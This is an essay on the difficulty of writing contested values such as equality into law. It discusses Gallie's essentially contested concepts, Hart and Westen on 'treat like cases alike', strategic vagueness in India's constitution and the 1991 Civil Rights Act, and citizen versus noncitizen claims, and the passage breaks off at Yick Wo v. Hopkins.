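# Writing a disputed value into a rule: why it is hard to choose a version when a society has not settled what it wants to protect

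## How one value can have several versions

To codify a value is to write it into a rule that other people must apply, such as a statute, a regulation or a computer program. Constitutions and statutes include values such as equality, justice and privacy, but people who support the same value often disagree about what it requires. A version of a value is a specific account of what it requires. A value is unsettled if a society endorses it without having chosen among its versions. Anyone who codifies an unsettled value either chooses a version or leaves that choice to the officials who apply the rule, because they need a version to decide cases.

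Almost everyone agrees that people should be treated equally. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) describes an American city where women make up only ten percent of recent police recruits. Few women apply, and those who do succeed less often than men because fewer of them reach the minimum height. Critics say the department treats women unequally by choosing an entry test that excludes many of them and by giving too little weight to their abilities and interests. The department can answer that it treats everyone equally, since it holds all applicants to the same minimum height and rejects short men too. Both sides have the facts right and use the word "equal" correctly, but they hold different versions of equality, and the city has not chosen between them.

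### Concept and conception

Philosophers call the idea that people share a concept, and each particular account of what it requires a conception. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) applied this distinction to justice. He wrote that people with different conceptions can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because each person is free to interpret "arbitrary" and "proper" using the principles in their own conception about which similarities and differences among people matter. Both sides in the police dispute oppose arbitrary distinctions, but they disagree about whether a height line is one.

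In 1972 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated the distinction by imagining that he told his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never thought about, and he would admit that one of his examples was mistaken if a child persuaded him of it. He would be appealing to the concept of fairness, and the children would have to work out a conception for themselves. If he told them instead to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, he would be laying down a conception that they need only apply. Similarly, a drafter who writes "treat applicants fairly" leaves whoever runs the recruitment office to choose a version of fairness, while a drafter who sets a fixed height or a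 points formula makes that choice in the rule itself.

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people with rival conceptions of some concepts can argue reasonably and still not converge, however long they argue. He illustrated this with an imaginary sports championship that has no points, judges or closing date. The teams play a game something like skittles, and the title belongs to whichever team plays it best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in swerve or spin. At any moment, one team clearly has the largest and loudest following, but supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions and try to win people over. They disagree about both which team deserves the title and what the proper test for awarding it is.

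Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word is a term of praise, which credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently without absurdity.
4. New circumstances may change what counts as a good instance, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.
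6. All the parties trace the concept back to an original model whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that continued competition among them keeps up or develops what was good in that model better than anything else would.

The last two conditions answer the objection that the parties may be using one word for two different things, and would stop arguing once somebody pointed this out. Gallie thought they were arguing about the same thing because they share a common model. He was less sure of the seventh condition, and wondered whether competition over the word "democracy" did more to inflame conflicts between nations than to improve anyone's democracy.

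Democracy was one of Gallie's real examples. Some people mean by it mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and others continuous participation in political life at every level. He thought social justice had only two versions. In one, justice means that people receive what their merit has earned. In the other, people co-operate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life, and justice means distributing the product so that everyone who co-operates has such a life. He found the same opposition in two parables from the Gospels. In one, a master rewards the servants who put his money to good use. In the other, a vineyard owner pays the labourers who came last as much as those who worked all day. If Gallie is right, a drafter cannot expect the parties to settle on one version just because they have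 had more time to argue.

### Unclear words, competing values and choices nobody has made

Disputes over values have three sources of difficulty that are easy to confuse, and each needs a different remedy. One is that a rule's words may not clearly cover every case. The standard example in legal theory is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to explain what he called open texture. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, airplanes and roller skates share some of a car's features but lack others, and no convention settles whether the word covers them. Rules of interpretation can reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words.

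Unclear borders of this kind are the easiest difficulty to fix, because the drafter can add a definition that mentions bicycles. But a rigid definition also decides cases that nobody has yet seen, and Hart thought that legislators who define too tightly will sometimes exclude things they would have wanted to allow.

Defining a rule's terms does not resolve a conflict between two values. Hart's example is the legal duty to take reasonable care. A driver who stops, looks and listens at a crossing usually gives up very little, but if a man in the car is bleeding to death on the way to hospital, stopping delays the rescue. The instruction is still clear, but somebody has to decide whether safety at the crossing or the speed of the rescue matters more, or strike a balance between them.

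Hart asks what should happen when a child brings an electric toy car to a park where vehicles are banned. The people who wrote the rule had decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding cars, buses and motor-cycles. They had not decided whether to give up some of that peace so that children could play with such toys, because the question had never come up. Hart calls this a "relative indeterminacy of aim".

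The purpose of a rule can help officials decide some cases but not others. Lon Fuller, Hart's American opponent in a 1958 exchange, argued that officials should look to that purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the rule covered it without knowing what the rule was for. His argument is persuasive about the truck, but it does not help with the toy car, because the lawmakers' purpose does not extend to the point in dispute.

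The police case is mostly of this last kind. "Height" is not vague, since a tape measure is enough to check who passes. Values may conflict to some extent if tall officers do the job better. But even people who care only about equality would disagree about the rule, because the city endorsed equality without deciding whether that meant the same test for everyone or a test with similar effects on men and women. Lawmakers sometimes leave such a question open on purpose. Whatever the reason, the question concerns the core meaning of equality rather than borderline cases, and more careful wording cannot settle it until someone decides what the wording should express.

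### "Treat like cases alike"

The most familiar attempt to give equality a definite content is the precept that like cases deserve like treatment, which goes back to Aristotle. He understood it as a proportion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) writes it as an equation. If one person has the relevant quality in the amount X and another has it in the amount Y, then their shares X′ and Y′ should satisfy

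X / Y = X′ / Y′.

Suppose two workers must divide 100 coins. One worked 30 hours and has one child; the other worked 10 hours and has three children. If the relevant quality is hours worked, the first worker gets 75 coins and the second gets 25. If it is number of children, the first gets 25 and the second gets 75. Both divisions satisfy the equation because each is proportional to the chosen quality. Aristocrats and egalitarians can both accept the equation, since they differ only over what to put in for X and Y.

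Hart called the precept "treat like cases alike" "an empty form" until someone has established which resemblances and differences are relevant. Any group of people are alike in some ways and unlike in others. A court can justly ignore hair color when it punishes murderers, but it would be unjust to treat the sane and the insane identically. The precept alone provides no way to determine which of these differences is relevant.

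In a 1982 article, *The Empty Idea of Equality*, the American law professor Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like people alike is meaningless without outside values and superfluous once someone has supplied them. No two people are alike in every respect, so "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter for the treatment in question. Knowing which respects matter requires a standard for who should get what. But anyone who has that standard can use it to decide how to treat each person, without comparing them. Westen also thought that the principle causes confusion, and wanted lawyers to stop using it.

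Waldron tests the argument on voting. A country about to adopt democracy considers counting college graduates' votes double. A liberal objects that people are equally rational, so their votes should count equally. This objection rests on the premise that votes should be weighted in proportion to rationality, which does not involve equality. It leads to equal votes if people are equally rational and to unequal votes if they are not. Westen's 1990 book, which Waldron was reviewing, treats disparate impact in the same way. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm a neutral practice does to one group, whatever the intention behind it. On Westen's account, to complain about the height rule's impact on women is just to say that height is an unjust test for some of the people who face it.

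Several lawyers answered Westen. Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that people need the idea to see that a difference in treatment matters at all. Westen's case about the formula itself has held up well. Peters (1997), who defends a different principle of equality, agrees that "equals are entitled to equal treatment" is a tautology.

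In his own reply, Waldron grants that people must look beneath the word "equality" for the standard that decides who gets what, and then asks how they should choose it. His example is the distribution of gas masks in Israel during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991. By his account, the government gave masks to citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, where some missiles had also landed, and said there were not enough for everyone. When there are too few masks, everyone can have the same number only if nobody gets one, so the government needs some order of priority.

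Waldron compares three rules for distributing masks. A rule that puts rescue workers first leaves many people without masks, but gives each of them a better chance of help after an attack. A rule that puts the most exposed people first can also be justified to everyone. Suppose that people with a sealed room at home face a ten percent risk of harm in an attack and people without one face a fifty percent risk. Giving masks to the second group would lower their risk to about ten percent. A rule that puts citizens first offers noncitizens nothing comparable. An official may claim to have considered noncitizens' interests, but only in the sense of having gone through a list of names and decided against some of them. Waldron concludes that equal concern for everyone under the government's control counts against putting citizens first, but he does not think it settles the choice between rescue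 workers and the most exposed.

Dworkin described a parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Flipping a coin would give each child the same chance, but Dworkin said it would still fail to treat them as equals. Westen objected that Dworkin was simply preferring one rule, medicine according to need, to another, medicine by lot. Waldron calls this objection "correct but superficial", because a commitment to equal concern may be the reason for preferring need.

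Waldron has the stronger argument here, but equality can rule out only some candidates and may leave several. Ruling out the citizens-first rule also depends on a premise that its defenders can reject. They can say that a state owes its own members more than it owes other people, which shifts the dispute from masks to who belongs to the group whose members are owed equal concern.

### Three questions for anyone who writes a version of equality

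The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article says political philosophy is concerned with what kind of equality there should be, "and with respect to whom and when". A drafter can treat these as three separate questions.

A drafter who writes equality into a rule must decide whom it covers. Most theories of equality deal with people inside a single society, though according to the encyclopedia there is no evident rationale for that limit. Some theorists limit equality further by tying a fair share to participation in social co-operation, which raises a problem about children and people too disabled to work. The drafter must also decide whether to compare individuals or groups such as women and ethnic minorities.

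Equality is always equality in some respect, such as height, income or legal rights. A police department can give every applicant the same test without giving them all the same chance of passing it. Even a narrow version of equality may need refining, since two votes can be equal in that each cancels the other but unequal in how likely they are to affect the result. Whether things count as equal also depends on how finely they are measured. Waldron points out that a grocer's crude scale will show one pound for both an object of 15.71 ounces and one of 16.01. An intelligence test would show large differences among voters, while a test for the bare capacity to reason would show almost none. The choice between the tests depends on what the comparison is for.

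Whether a rule treats people equally can depend on the date from which equality is measured. Hart noticed that justice covers both the sharing out of benefits and burdens and the repair of an injury. When an injury is being repaired, people speak of equality as something "to be restored when it is disturbed". Suppose that one family seized another's field a generation ago, and that the local council now taxes and subsidises both families under identical rules. The council treats them equally if we count from today, but if we count from the day before the seizure, one family is still short of a field, and identical rules keep it that way.

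Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If a city compares how applicants are tested, starting from the day they apply, it will find the height rule perfectly equal. It will probably find the rule unequal if it compares all adult residents' chances of a police career, starting from before any earlier exclusion of women.

### Whether there is a right answer to find

Dworkin thought that there usually is a right answer, even when the question is difficult and people answer it differently. Judges who disagree about a hard case argue as though one of them must be right, and he thought they were justified in doing so. On his theory, the right answer follows from the principles that fit the community's past legal decisions and show them in their best moral light. Someone judging the height rule would ask which account of equality best explains and justifies the commitments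 the country has already made, including its laws against sex discrimination.

Hart took the opposite view of at least some official decisions. When a legislature tells an agency to make sure an industry charges only a "fair rate", a few extreme rates are clearly unfair. Between those extremes, Hart saw no "uniquely correct answer", only reasonable compromises among conflicting interests.

Gallie doubted that any general principle could show which use of a contested concept is best, but he still saw a point in arguing, because evidence can count in a dispute that it will never settle. For example, a wavering supporter of one skittles team might watch a rival team play and see more clearly what was admirable in the original game. That person then has a reason to change sides. Supporters of a third team may feel some force in the same performance but stay with their own team.

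Anti-realists go further and deny that there are moral facts. On one such view, which Hart describes without adopting, morality consists of human attitudes to conduct, which may vary between societies or individuals. Gallie called philosophers like this "attitude-moralists" and reported that they usually claim people in a moral dispute have nothing of substance to argue about except the observable facts. He accepted that differences of attitude lie behind the disputes he was describing, and that it may take history or psychology to explain them. But he thought it was a mistake to infer that nobody ever changes sides for a good reason.

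These philosophical positions are far apart, but each leaves the person who has to write the rule in difficulty. If Dworkin is right, a drafter may have found the correct version of equality, but her opponents believe the same of their versions, and she has no way to show them that hers is correct. Even if they conceded the point, being right about what a law should contain does not give anyone the power to enact it, just as working out the best rate of income tax does not give an economist the power to collect it. If Gallie is right, she has taken one side in the dispute, and supporters of the other versions have respectable grounds for complaint. If the anti-realists are right, the rule expresses her attitudes, and people with quite different attitudes will have to live under it. In each case she needs authority from an office or procedure that gives those who disagree with her a reason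 to go along. A majority vote is the obvious candidate, though its legitimacy on such questions is also open to argument.

The positions differ on how to interpret a later change to the rule. A follower of Dworkin can say that the first drafter made a mistake. An anti-realist would say that people's attitudes have changed and that there was no fact for the first drafter to get wrong.

### Equal protection and automated decisions

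In the United States, judges do much of the choosing. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, Cohen explains that this guarantee requires a state to treat people alike only if they are alike, and that the principle of equality contains no standard for deciding who is alike.

Courts uphold most legal distinctions, such as those between tax brackets, if they have a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Official racial classifications face strict scrutiny, a far more demanding test that requires the government to show a compelling purpose and means narrowly tailored to it. Strict scrutiny gives part of the answer that Westen found missing, since it makes race a very hard difference for a government to rely on. But it does not settle the dispute between the two main readings of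 anti-discrimination law, one directed against classifying people by race at all and the other against keeping a racial group in a subordinate position.

Software developers now make choices of this kind too. An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, using written rules or patterns learned from data. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) cover both systems that decide on their own and systems that make recommendations to a human official. They point out that such a system applies the same decision rules to everyone it affects, whereas a single human decision-maker reaches only a limited number of people. They also ask who should choose among the possible meanings of a right or a value when regulators themselves disagree about what it means.

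Developers who want a fair system usually write fairness as a mathematical constraint on its predictions. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, expect the groups that build these systems and those affected by them to keep disputing any such definition. A legislature can enact the word "fair" and leave its meaning to later cases, but a programmer needs a particular formula before the system can produce any decisions.

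## Why laws leave the choice of version open

Legislators often leave a word such as "fair" undefined because a definition would lose them votes they need. Choosing an open phrase on purpose when a precise one was available is called strategic vagueness. Two groups that hold different versions of a value look for words they can both accept, perhaps the name of the value or a phrase from an old court case. Each group votes for those words because it expects its own reading to prevail later, or because it prefers an uncertain law to no law. One version then takes effect for the people concerned when an agency writes guidelines, a judge decides a lawsuit or an official turns down an application.

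An example with made-up numbers shows why both groups might agree to this. Suppose each group scores its own version at 10, its rival's at 0 and no law at all at 4. A precise law gives one group 10 and the other 0, so the group that would lose tries to block it. With an open phrase, a group's expected score is 10 times its chance of winning in court, so it will vote yes if it puts that chance above 40 percent. If both groups put their chances at 60 percent, both will vote yes, although at least one of them is too hopeful. But the bargain doesn't require either group to misjudge its chances. If both correctly see the odds as even, they will still vote yes, because an expected score of 5 is better than 4.

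### Agreement on words and agreement on results

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such bargains incompletely theorized agreements and distinguishes two kinds. In one, people agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, but disagree about how it applies. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers this kind crucial to constitution-making. In Rawls's terms, the drafters write down a concept without specifying a particular conception of it.

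People may also agree on a result without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, found that participants in legal disputes often do this. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular and explain only as much as the case requires. For example, two judges might hear a challenge to the police department's minimum height. One believes equality requires tests with similar effects on men and women, while the other believes it requires only tests that measure something the job needs. Both can strike down the height rule because the department has no evidence that taller officers do better work, and neither has to persuade the other.

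Sunstein values such agreements because they make society more stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect. But the agreements settle very little. If the department next adopts a running test that most women fail, and has some evidence that fast runners make better officers, the two judges will probably disagree, and their earlier ruling will not help them resolve it.

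### Constitutions that postpone the choice

*Constitution-writing in deeply divided societies* (Lerner, 2010) covers three countries whose founders disagreed about the national or religious character of the state. Such disagreements are hard to compromise on because the parties cannot split the difference as they could with money. In June 1950 Israel's parliament put off writing a formal constitution and decided to build one gradually from separate Basic Laws. The Irish constitution of 1922 contained contradictory provisions, deriving all authority from the people of Ireland but making the British king head of state. India's drafters finished a constitution but left some of its most disputed questions to later parliaments.

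One of those questions concerned personal law, the rules on matters such as marriage and inheritance, which differed by religious community. Some members of India's Constituent Assembly wanted a uniform civil code, a single secular law for every citizen. Many Muslims wanted to keep their own law. Both positions can claim to treat people equally, one by giving each citizen the same rules and the other by giving each community the same respect. Muslims made up about twelve percent of the population, and after the 1947 partition and the accompanying riots, those who had stayed in India were very unsure of their future. The framers wanted to reassure them that the constitution would protect their cultural identity.

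They included the code in Article 44 but put it among the Directive Principles, a part of the constitution that no court can enforce. This let supporters say that India had committed itself to a code, while opponents knew that no judge could impose it. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, told worried members in November 1948 that a future parliament might begin with a code that applied only to people who chose to be bound by it.

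In 1955 and 1956 India's parliament secularised Hindu law and left Muslim law in force. More than half a century after the debates, India still had no uniform code. Lerner concluded that an arrangement meant to be flexible had become in many ways more rigid than a formal constitution. The dispute has continued, and in 2024 the state of Uttarakhand enacted its own uniform code.

The assembly set a deadline for its other major dispute, over a national language. No language had a majority of speakers, and the members argued for three years. They made Hindi the "official language of the Union", kept English for official purposes and provided for a parliamentary committee to review the matter after fifteen years. English became more entrenched in the meantime. In the 1960s violent riots broke out in non-Hindi-speaking states, and parliament gave up on uniting the country's law around one Indian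 language. The delay let the founders finish their constitution but did not bring the two sides closer.

Ireland settled the question within fifteen years by removing every trace of the monarchy from its constitution. The contradictory text and the weakening of the British Empire had both allowed this. Postponing a choice tends to favour whoever gains strength afterwards, and the drafters cannot be sure who that will be.

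In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) argue that constitution-makers may give up control in this way to avoid two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time, effort and conflict it takes to reach agreement. They are lower when the parties only have to agree that a subject should be regulated. In Kenya, for example, people on both sides of the abortion debate wanted rules on abortion but disagreed completely about what they should be. Error costs arise when a choice turns out differently from what its makers expected. In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition party pushed for limits on presidential power because it thought it would do better in parliamentary elections. It then won the presidency in 2000 and was hampered by the limits it had demanded.

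The two scholars counted clauses that expressly leave a matter to be regulated "by law", meaning by ordinary legislation. They checked 120 topics in 981 constitutions and found at least one such clause in 59 percent of them. Each additional clause was associated with a risk of the constitution being replaced that was about five percent lower, after they allowed for the country's wealth, level of democracy and ethnic divisions. This correlation doesn't show that the clauses help constitutions last, because politicians who can agree to postpone a question may simply be better at cooperating. The result also concerns only clauses that assign the choice to the legislature, whereas a vague word doesn't specify who will choose and in practice often leaves the choice to judges.

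### "Business necessity" in the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination in the United States. In 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court applied it to a power company that required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. These requirements disqualified a disproportionate number of Black employees. The Court held that an employer had to justify a requirement with such a disparate impact as a "business necessity", even if it had not meant to discriminate.

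The justices never settled how necessary a practice had to be. Spiropoulos (1996), in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, examined seven Supreme Court opinions from *Griggs* onwards and found two lines of cases. In one, an employer had to show that a requirement was close to strictly necessary, for example "essential to good job performance". In the other, the requirement only had to serve a legitimate business purpose. These standards correspond to different versions of equality. Under the strict standard, an employer may keep a test that excludes more members of one group only if the job requires it. The lenient standard is closer to the police department's defence of its height rule, that everyone takes the same test, though the employer still needs a sensible reason for using the test.

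In 1989, a bare majority of the Court chose the lenient standard in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. The case came from Alaskan salmon canneries where white workers held most of the skilled, better-paid jobs, and Filipinos and Alaska Natives held most of the others. The majority held that a challenged practice did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable" to the business. It also shifted to the workers the burden of proving that the employer's justification failed.

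Civil rights groups asked Congress to reverse the decision. President George H. W. Bush objected that a strict standard would lead employers to hire by quota, since a company whose workforce matches the population has little to fear from a disparate impact suit. He vetoed a bill in October 1990, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In his veto message, printed as a U.S. Senate document, he also complained that one of the bill's rules of interpretation would leave people guessing how courts would use it. Bush had already offered, in *Statement on Civil Rights Legislation*, to move the burden of proof back to employers, but how much they would have to prove was still in dispute.

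In 1991 supporters of the bill tried to settle that with a definition. The House bill defined "required by business necessity" as bearing "a significant and manifest relationship to the requirements for effective job performance", according to the summary on Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The administration threatened another veto in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991), reproduced by the American Presidency Project. Senator John Danforth, a Missouri Republican, worked on a compromise. Laffer (1991) attacked it as one more quota bill in *The Danforth "Compromise"*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

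On 24 October 1991, after eleven hours of talks, the two sides reached a deal that dropped the definition. Under the final text, an employer must show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", but the Act defines neither phrase. One purpose of the Act, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* (2022), is to codify the two concepts as the Supreme Court had used them in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. But those decisions conflicted. As Spiropoulos puts it, Congress built the conflict into the legislation, so neither side can prove that its reading is the one Congress enacted.

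Congress even tried to keep courts from using members' speeches to decide the matter. It told them to consult, as legislative history on the point, only one short memorandum, which just repeated the reference to *Griggs* and the later cases.

Both sides applauded the deal despite the missing definition. In *Bush, Senate Leaders Applaud Rights Bill Compromise* (1991), the Los Angeles Times quoted Senator Edward Kennedy, the chief Democratic negotiator, calling it "a significant victory for civil rights", and Bush insisting, "It is not a quota bill." The newspaper described the omission as a key concession by the civil rights groups. George Mitchell, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the White House had given way on employers' use of apparently neutral standards such as height requirements and diplomas. He called the changes in wording a "fig leaf" to hide Bush's retreat.

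When Bush signed the Act on 21 November, he said that civil rights legislation had divided Americans for years and added, "No more" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). In a written statement issued the same day, also held by the library, he interpreted the disputed clause as overturning *Wards Cove* by moving the burden of proof and keeping the safeguards against quotas that justices had developed in earlier opinions, including those in the *Wards Cove* line. He told executive officials to treat an analysis by Senator Bob Dole, the Republican leader, as authoritative. A briefing paper in the Dole Collections likewise describes the compromise as leaving the required level of necessity unchanged. Supporters of the strict standard, however, claimed that Congress had restored *Griggs*.

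Clegg, who had worked on civil rights in Bush's Justice Department and strongly disliked disparate impact law, introduced a symposium in *Introduction* (1994). One contributor claimed victory for the administration on the *Wards Cove* issue, another thought it had failed to achieve its stated goals, and two more saw wins and losses for both sides, with the civil rights groups slightly ahead. Clegg himself answered "Both sides" to both "Who won?" and "Who lost?"

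Clegg also explains why each side might have preferred a deal on an uncertain law to another year of fighting. Bush faced an election year and a Senate close to overriding his veto. The civil rights groups had learned from their own survey that many Americans saw them as seeking special treatment for minorities, and the groups also risked losing Danforth's support.

### What open wording gains and costs

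The most immediate benefit was that the rest of the bill could pass. The Act let victims of intentional sex discrimination claim damages for harms such as emotional distress, whereas previously they could recover only back pay. Before the Act, a woman whose employer harassed her but did not dismiss her or deny her a promotion could recover nothing under Title VII. If the two sides had insisted on defining business necessity, she might have waited years for this unrelated remedy.

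Open wording also lets people learn from cases. Spiropoulos argues that the Supreme Court's apparently inconsistent decisions were strict about jobs whose requirements an employer can measure and more lenient about complex or dangerous jobs that call for judgement. He would read the Act the same way. A drafter who had picked one definition in 1991 would probably have applied it to every job. His reading is one of several, and the Act does not oblige a court to adopt it.

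Leaving the choice open also makes revision easier, at least when a legislature makes the choice. The South African constitution of 1996 requires the state to help citizens gain access to land on an equitable basis, and leaves the method to legislation. Ginsburg and Dixon report that officials later moved land grants away from poor individual landholders and towards larger groups and Black entrepreneurs, without amending the constitution. Many supporters of land reform thought the change was a mistake, but they could try to reverse it without an amendment too.

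A drawback is that people have to plan without knowing the rule. An employer that required a diploma in 1992 could not tell whether the requirement was lawful until somebody sued. The law's phrases have not become clearer since. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel was still advising the federal employment agency on what they mean, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

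The choice also moves to people voters did not elect. Selmi (2012) treats the relationship among the courts, Congress and the president as a game in which each tries to advance its own preferences, and argues that after 1991 the Supreme Court moved well away from its earlier approach to interpretation. If he is right, leaving the phrases to the courts was hardly neutral, because the outcome depended partly on who the judges would be. This complaint applies less to India's language clause, because elected members of parliament eventually decided the matter.

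When a law leaves a phrase undefined, the losing side may never find out that it has lost. If Congress had voted on a definition, that side would have known the same day and could have campaigned against the members responsible. Instead, it loses through a series of technical rulings over many years, while the politicians who voted for the phrase continue to claim success. The delay often harms people who did not negotiate it, such as applicants whom an employer rejected under a test that a court later finds unlawful, and who could not afford to sue.

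The value of the bargain depends largely on whether later cases can supply the answers the drafters lacked. The Act left open both whether a diploma predicts good work at a power plant and how much efficiency an employer should give up so that more members of an excluded group get jobs. Evidence from later cases can help answer only the first question, which is factual.

### Whether law should settle the dispute

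The American legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argued in a 1997 article, *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*, that a central function of law is to settle authoritatively what people are to do. People who disagree about justice still have to live together, and a common answer lets them do so even when some of them think it is wrong. If each official acted on his or her own reading of the constitution, the disagreement that made law necessary would return. Alexander and Schauer concluded that other officials should obey the Supreme Court's interpretations even when they think the Court is wrong, and defended the Court's 1958 decision that officials in Arkansas had to comply with its ruling against segregated schools.

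Their argument was about officials who disregard a court, but it also counts against legislators who enact a phrase because nobody agrees on what it means. The argument is weaker if a court soon decides the meaning, but judges can avoid questions too. The New Republic's *Playing It Safe* reviews a book by the law professor Lisa Kloppenberg, who wants the Supreme Court to stop avoiding controversial issues so that people have guidance and the law is more uniform.

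One reply is that having a settled answer matters more for some rules than for others. Drivers care much more that everyone keeps to the same side of the road than about which side it is. The legal scholar David Strauss argued that, for certain constitutional provisions, settling the question is likewise more important than settling it correctly. Ginsburg and Dixon accept this for those provisions but note that parties to a constitutional negotiation usually have clear preferences about the content. For these parties, a wrong answer does harm of its own, and entrenching it early makes that harm more difficult to undo.

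Enacting an answer may also fail to settle the dispute. Members of the Indian and Israeli assemblies warned that imposing the majority's view on a determined minority would make the conflict worse and might bring down the new democracy. If they were right, a clear clause would not have produced obedience or stability. This is a strong reason for delay in a country just out of a civil war or a partition, but a much weaker one for the United States in 1991, where employers and civil rights groups were used to obeying court decisions they disliked, including *Griggs* and *Wards Cove*.

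Delay can fail even where it is justified. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) found that courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia had used delay in some of the most successful recent systems of constitutional review. They also warn that it sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict.

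## Equal treatment of citizens and noncitizens

Drafters who promise equal treatment often do not specify whom the promise covers, as in the dispute over Israel's gas masks. Philosophers have given several answers to this question, and American and European law each use more than one.

### Four answers to one application

Suppose a woman enters a country on a visitor's visa, stays after it expires and cleans offices for the next twelve years. Her employer deducts income tax from her wages. When she loses the job, she applies for a housing benefit that the government pays out of general taxes to people on low incomes.

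One answer is that equality covers everyone subject to the state's laws. The philosopher Michael Blake argued in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that a state must justify its use of force to the people it coerces. A state that enforces property, contracts and taxes must therefore justify the inequalities these produce among the people who live under them. The cleaner lives under all these laws, so she has a claim. But a tourist on a two-week holiday must obey the law too, and hardly anyone thinks the host country owes tourists a housing benefit. A defender can reply that a tourist is subject to fewer laws for a shorter time, and is owed only things like police protection and a fair trial. This reply, however, makes length of stay matter as well as subjection to the law.

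The American political theorist Michael Walzer tied equality to living and working in a place. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he accepted that a political community may choose whom to admit, but objected to how western European countries treated the guest workers they had recruited. These workers did hard jobs for years without political rights and under threat of deportation. He compared them to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners with almost no prospect of citizenship, and the citizens who relied on them to a family ruling live-in servants. He wanted the state to offer such workers a path to citizenship. The cleaner does similar work, but no government recruited her. Officials can say that they never agreed to her stay, although this is less convincing if they taxed her for twelve years and took no action against her employer.

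Others would reserve the benefit for members. The British political theorist David Miller defends a moderate partiality towards compatriots in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), arguing that they have special duties to each other because they share a national identity and keep up common institutions. A state must still protect the human rights of everyone on its territory, so a hospital should treat the cleaner in an emergency. Under a strict members-only rule, however, she has no claim to a housing benefit that citizens set up for one another. Supporters of such a rule add that paying her would favour her over people who obeyed the immigration rules and are still waiting abroad. This is a serious objection, but the appeal to common institutions also supports her claim, since she has been paying for them, and Miller gives weight to what immigrants contribute.

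The political theorist Joseph Carens argues that people's claims on a society grow with the time they have lived in it. In *The Case for Amnesty* (2009) he described Marguerite Grimmond, who was born in the United States and moved to Scotland as a small child. At 80 she went abroad for the first time, on a family holiday to Australia, using an American passport. When she returned, officials told her that she had no right to stay in Britain. Carens expects readers to find this absurd, whatever her legal status, because she had spent her life there. He thinks that five years of settled residence should normally be enough for legal status, and that one or two years are probably too few. On his view, the cleaner should have had legal status long ago, with the same access to benefits as other residents. In her first year she could have claimed her wages, safe working conditions and emergency care,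 but probably not the housing benefit.

An obvious objection to a scale on which a migrant's claim to stay grows with time is that it rewards whoever avoids the authorities longest. Carens compares it to a statute of limitations, which stops the state from prosecuting many offences after some years even though the offender gains by not being caught. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a burglar who escapes prosecution isn't allowed to keep burgling, whereas the migrant is allowed to stay. A scale also needs a number of years, and there is no principle for choosing between four, five and seven.

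The answers differ less about the cleaner's twelfth year than about her first. After twelve years, only the strict members-only rule clearly excludes her, and even under that rule it is hard to explain why her taxes don't count. In her first year, she already has a claim if being subject to the law is enough, a residence rule depends on what counts as living somewhere, and Carens would let the government refuse. A scale fits most people's reactions to both the tourist and Mrs Grimmond, which is probably why so many laws contain one.

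### "Any person" in American law

The Equal Protection Clause forbids a state to deny equal protection to "any person within its jurisdiction". Its drafters wrote "person" here, although they used "citizens" elsewhere in the same section. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court applied the clause to Chinese nationals in San Francisco, where officials had refused laundry permits to about two hundred Chinese owners while granting them to nearly all other applicants. The clause has covered noncitizens ever since, and later cases concern what they can claim under it.

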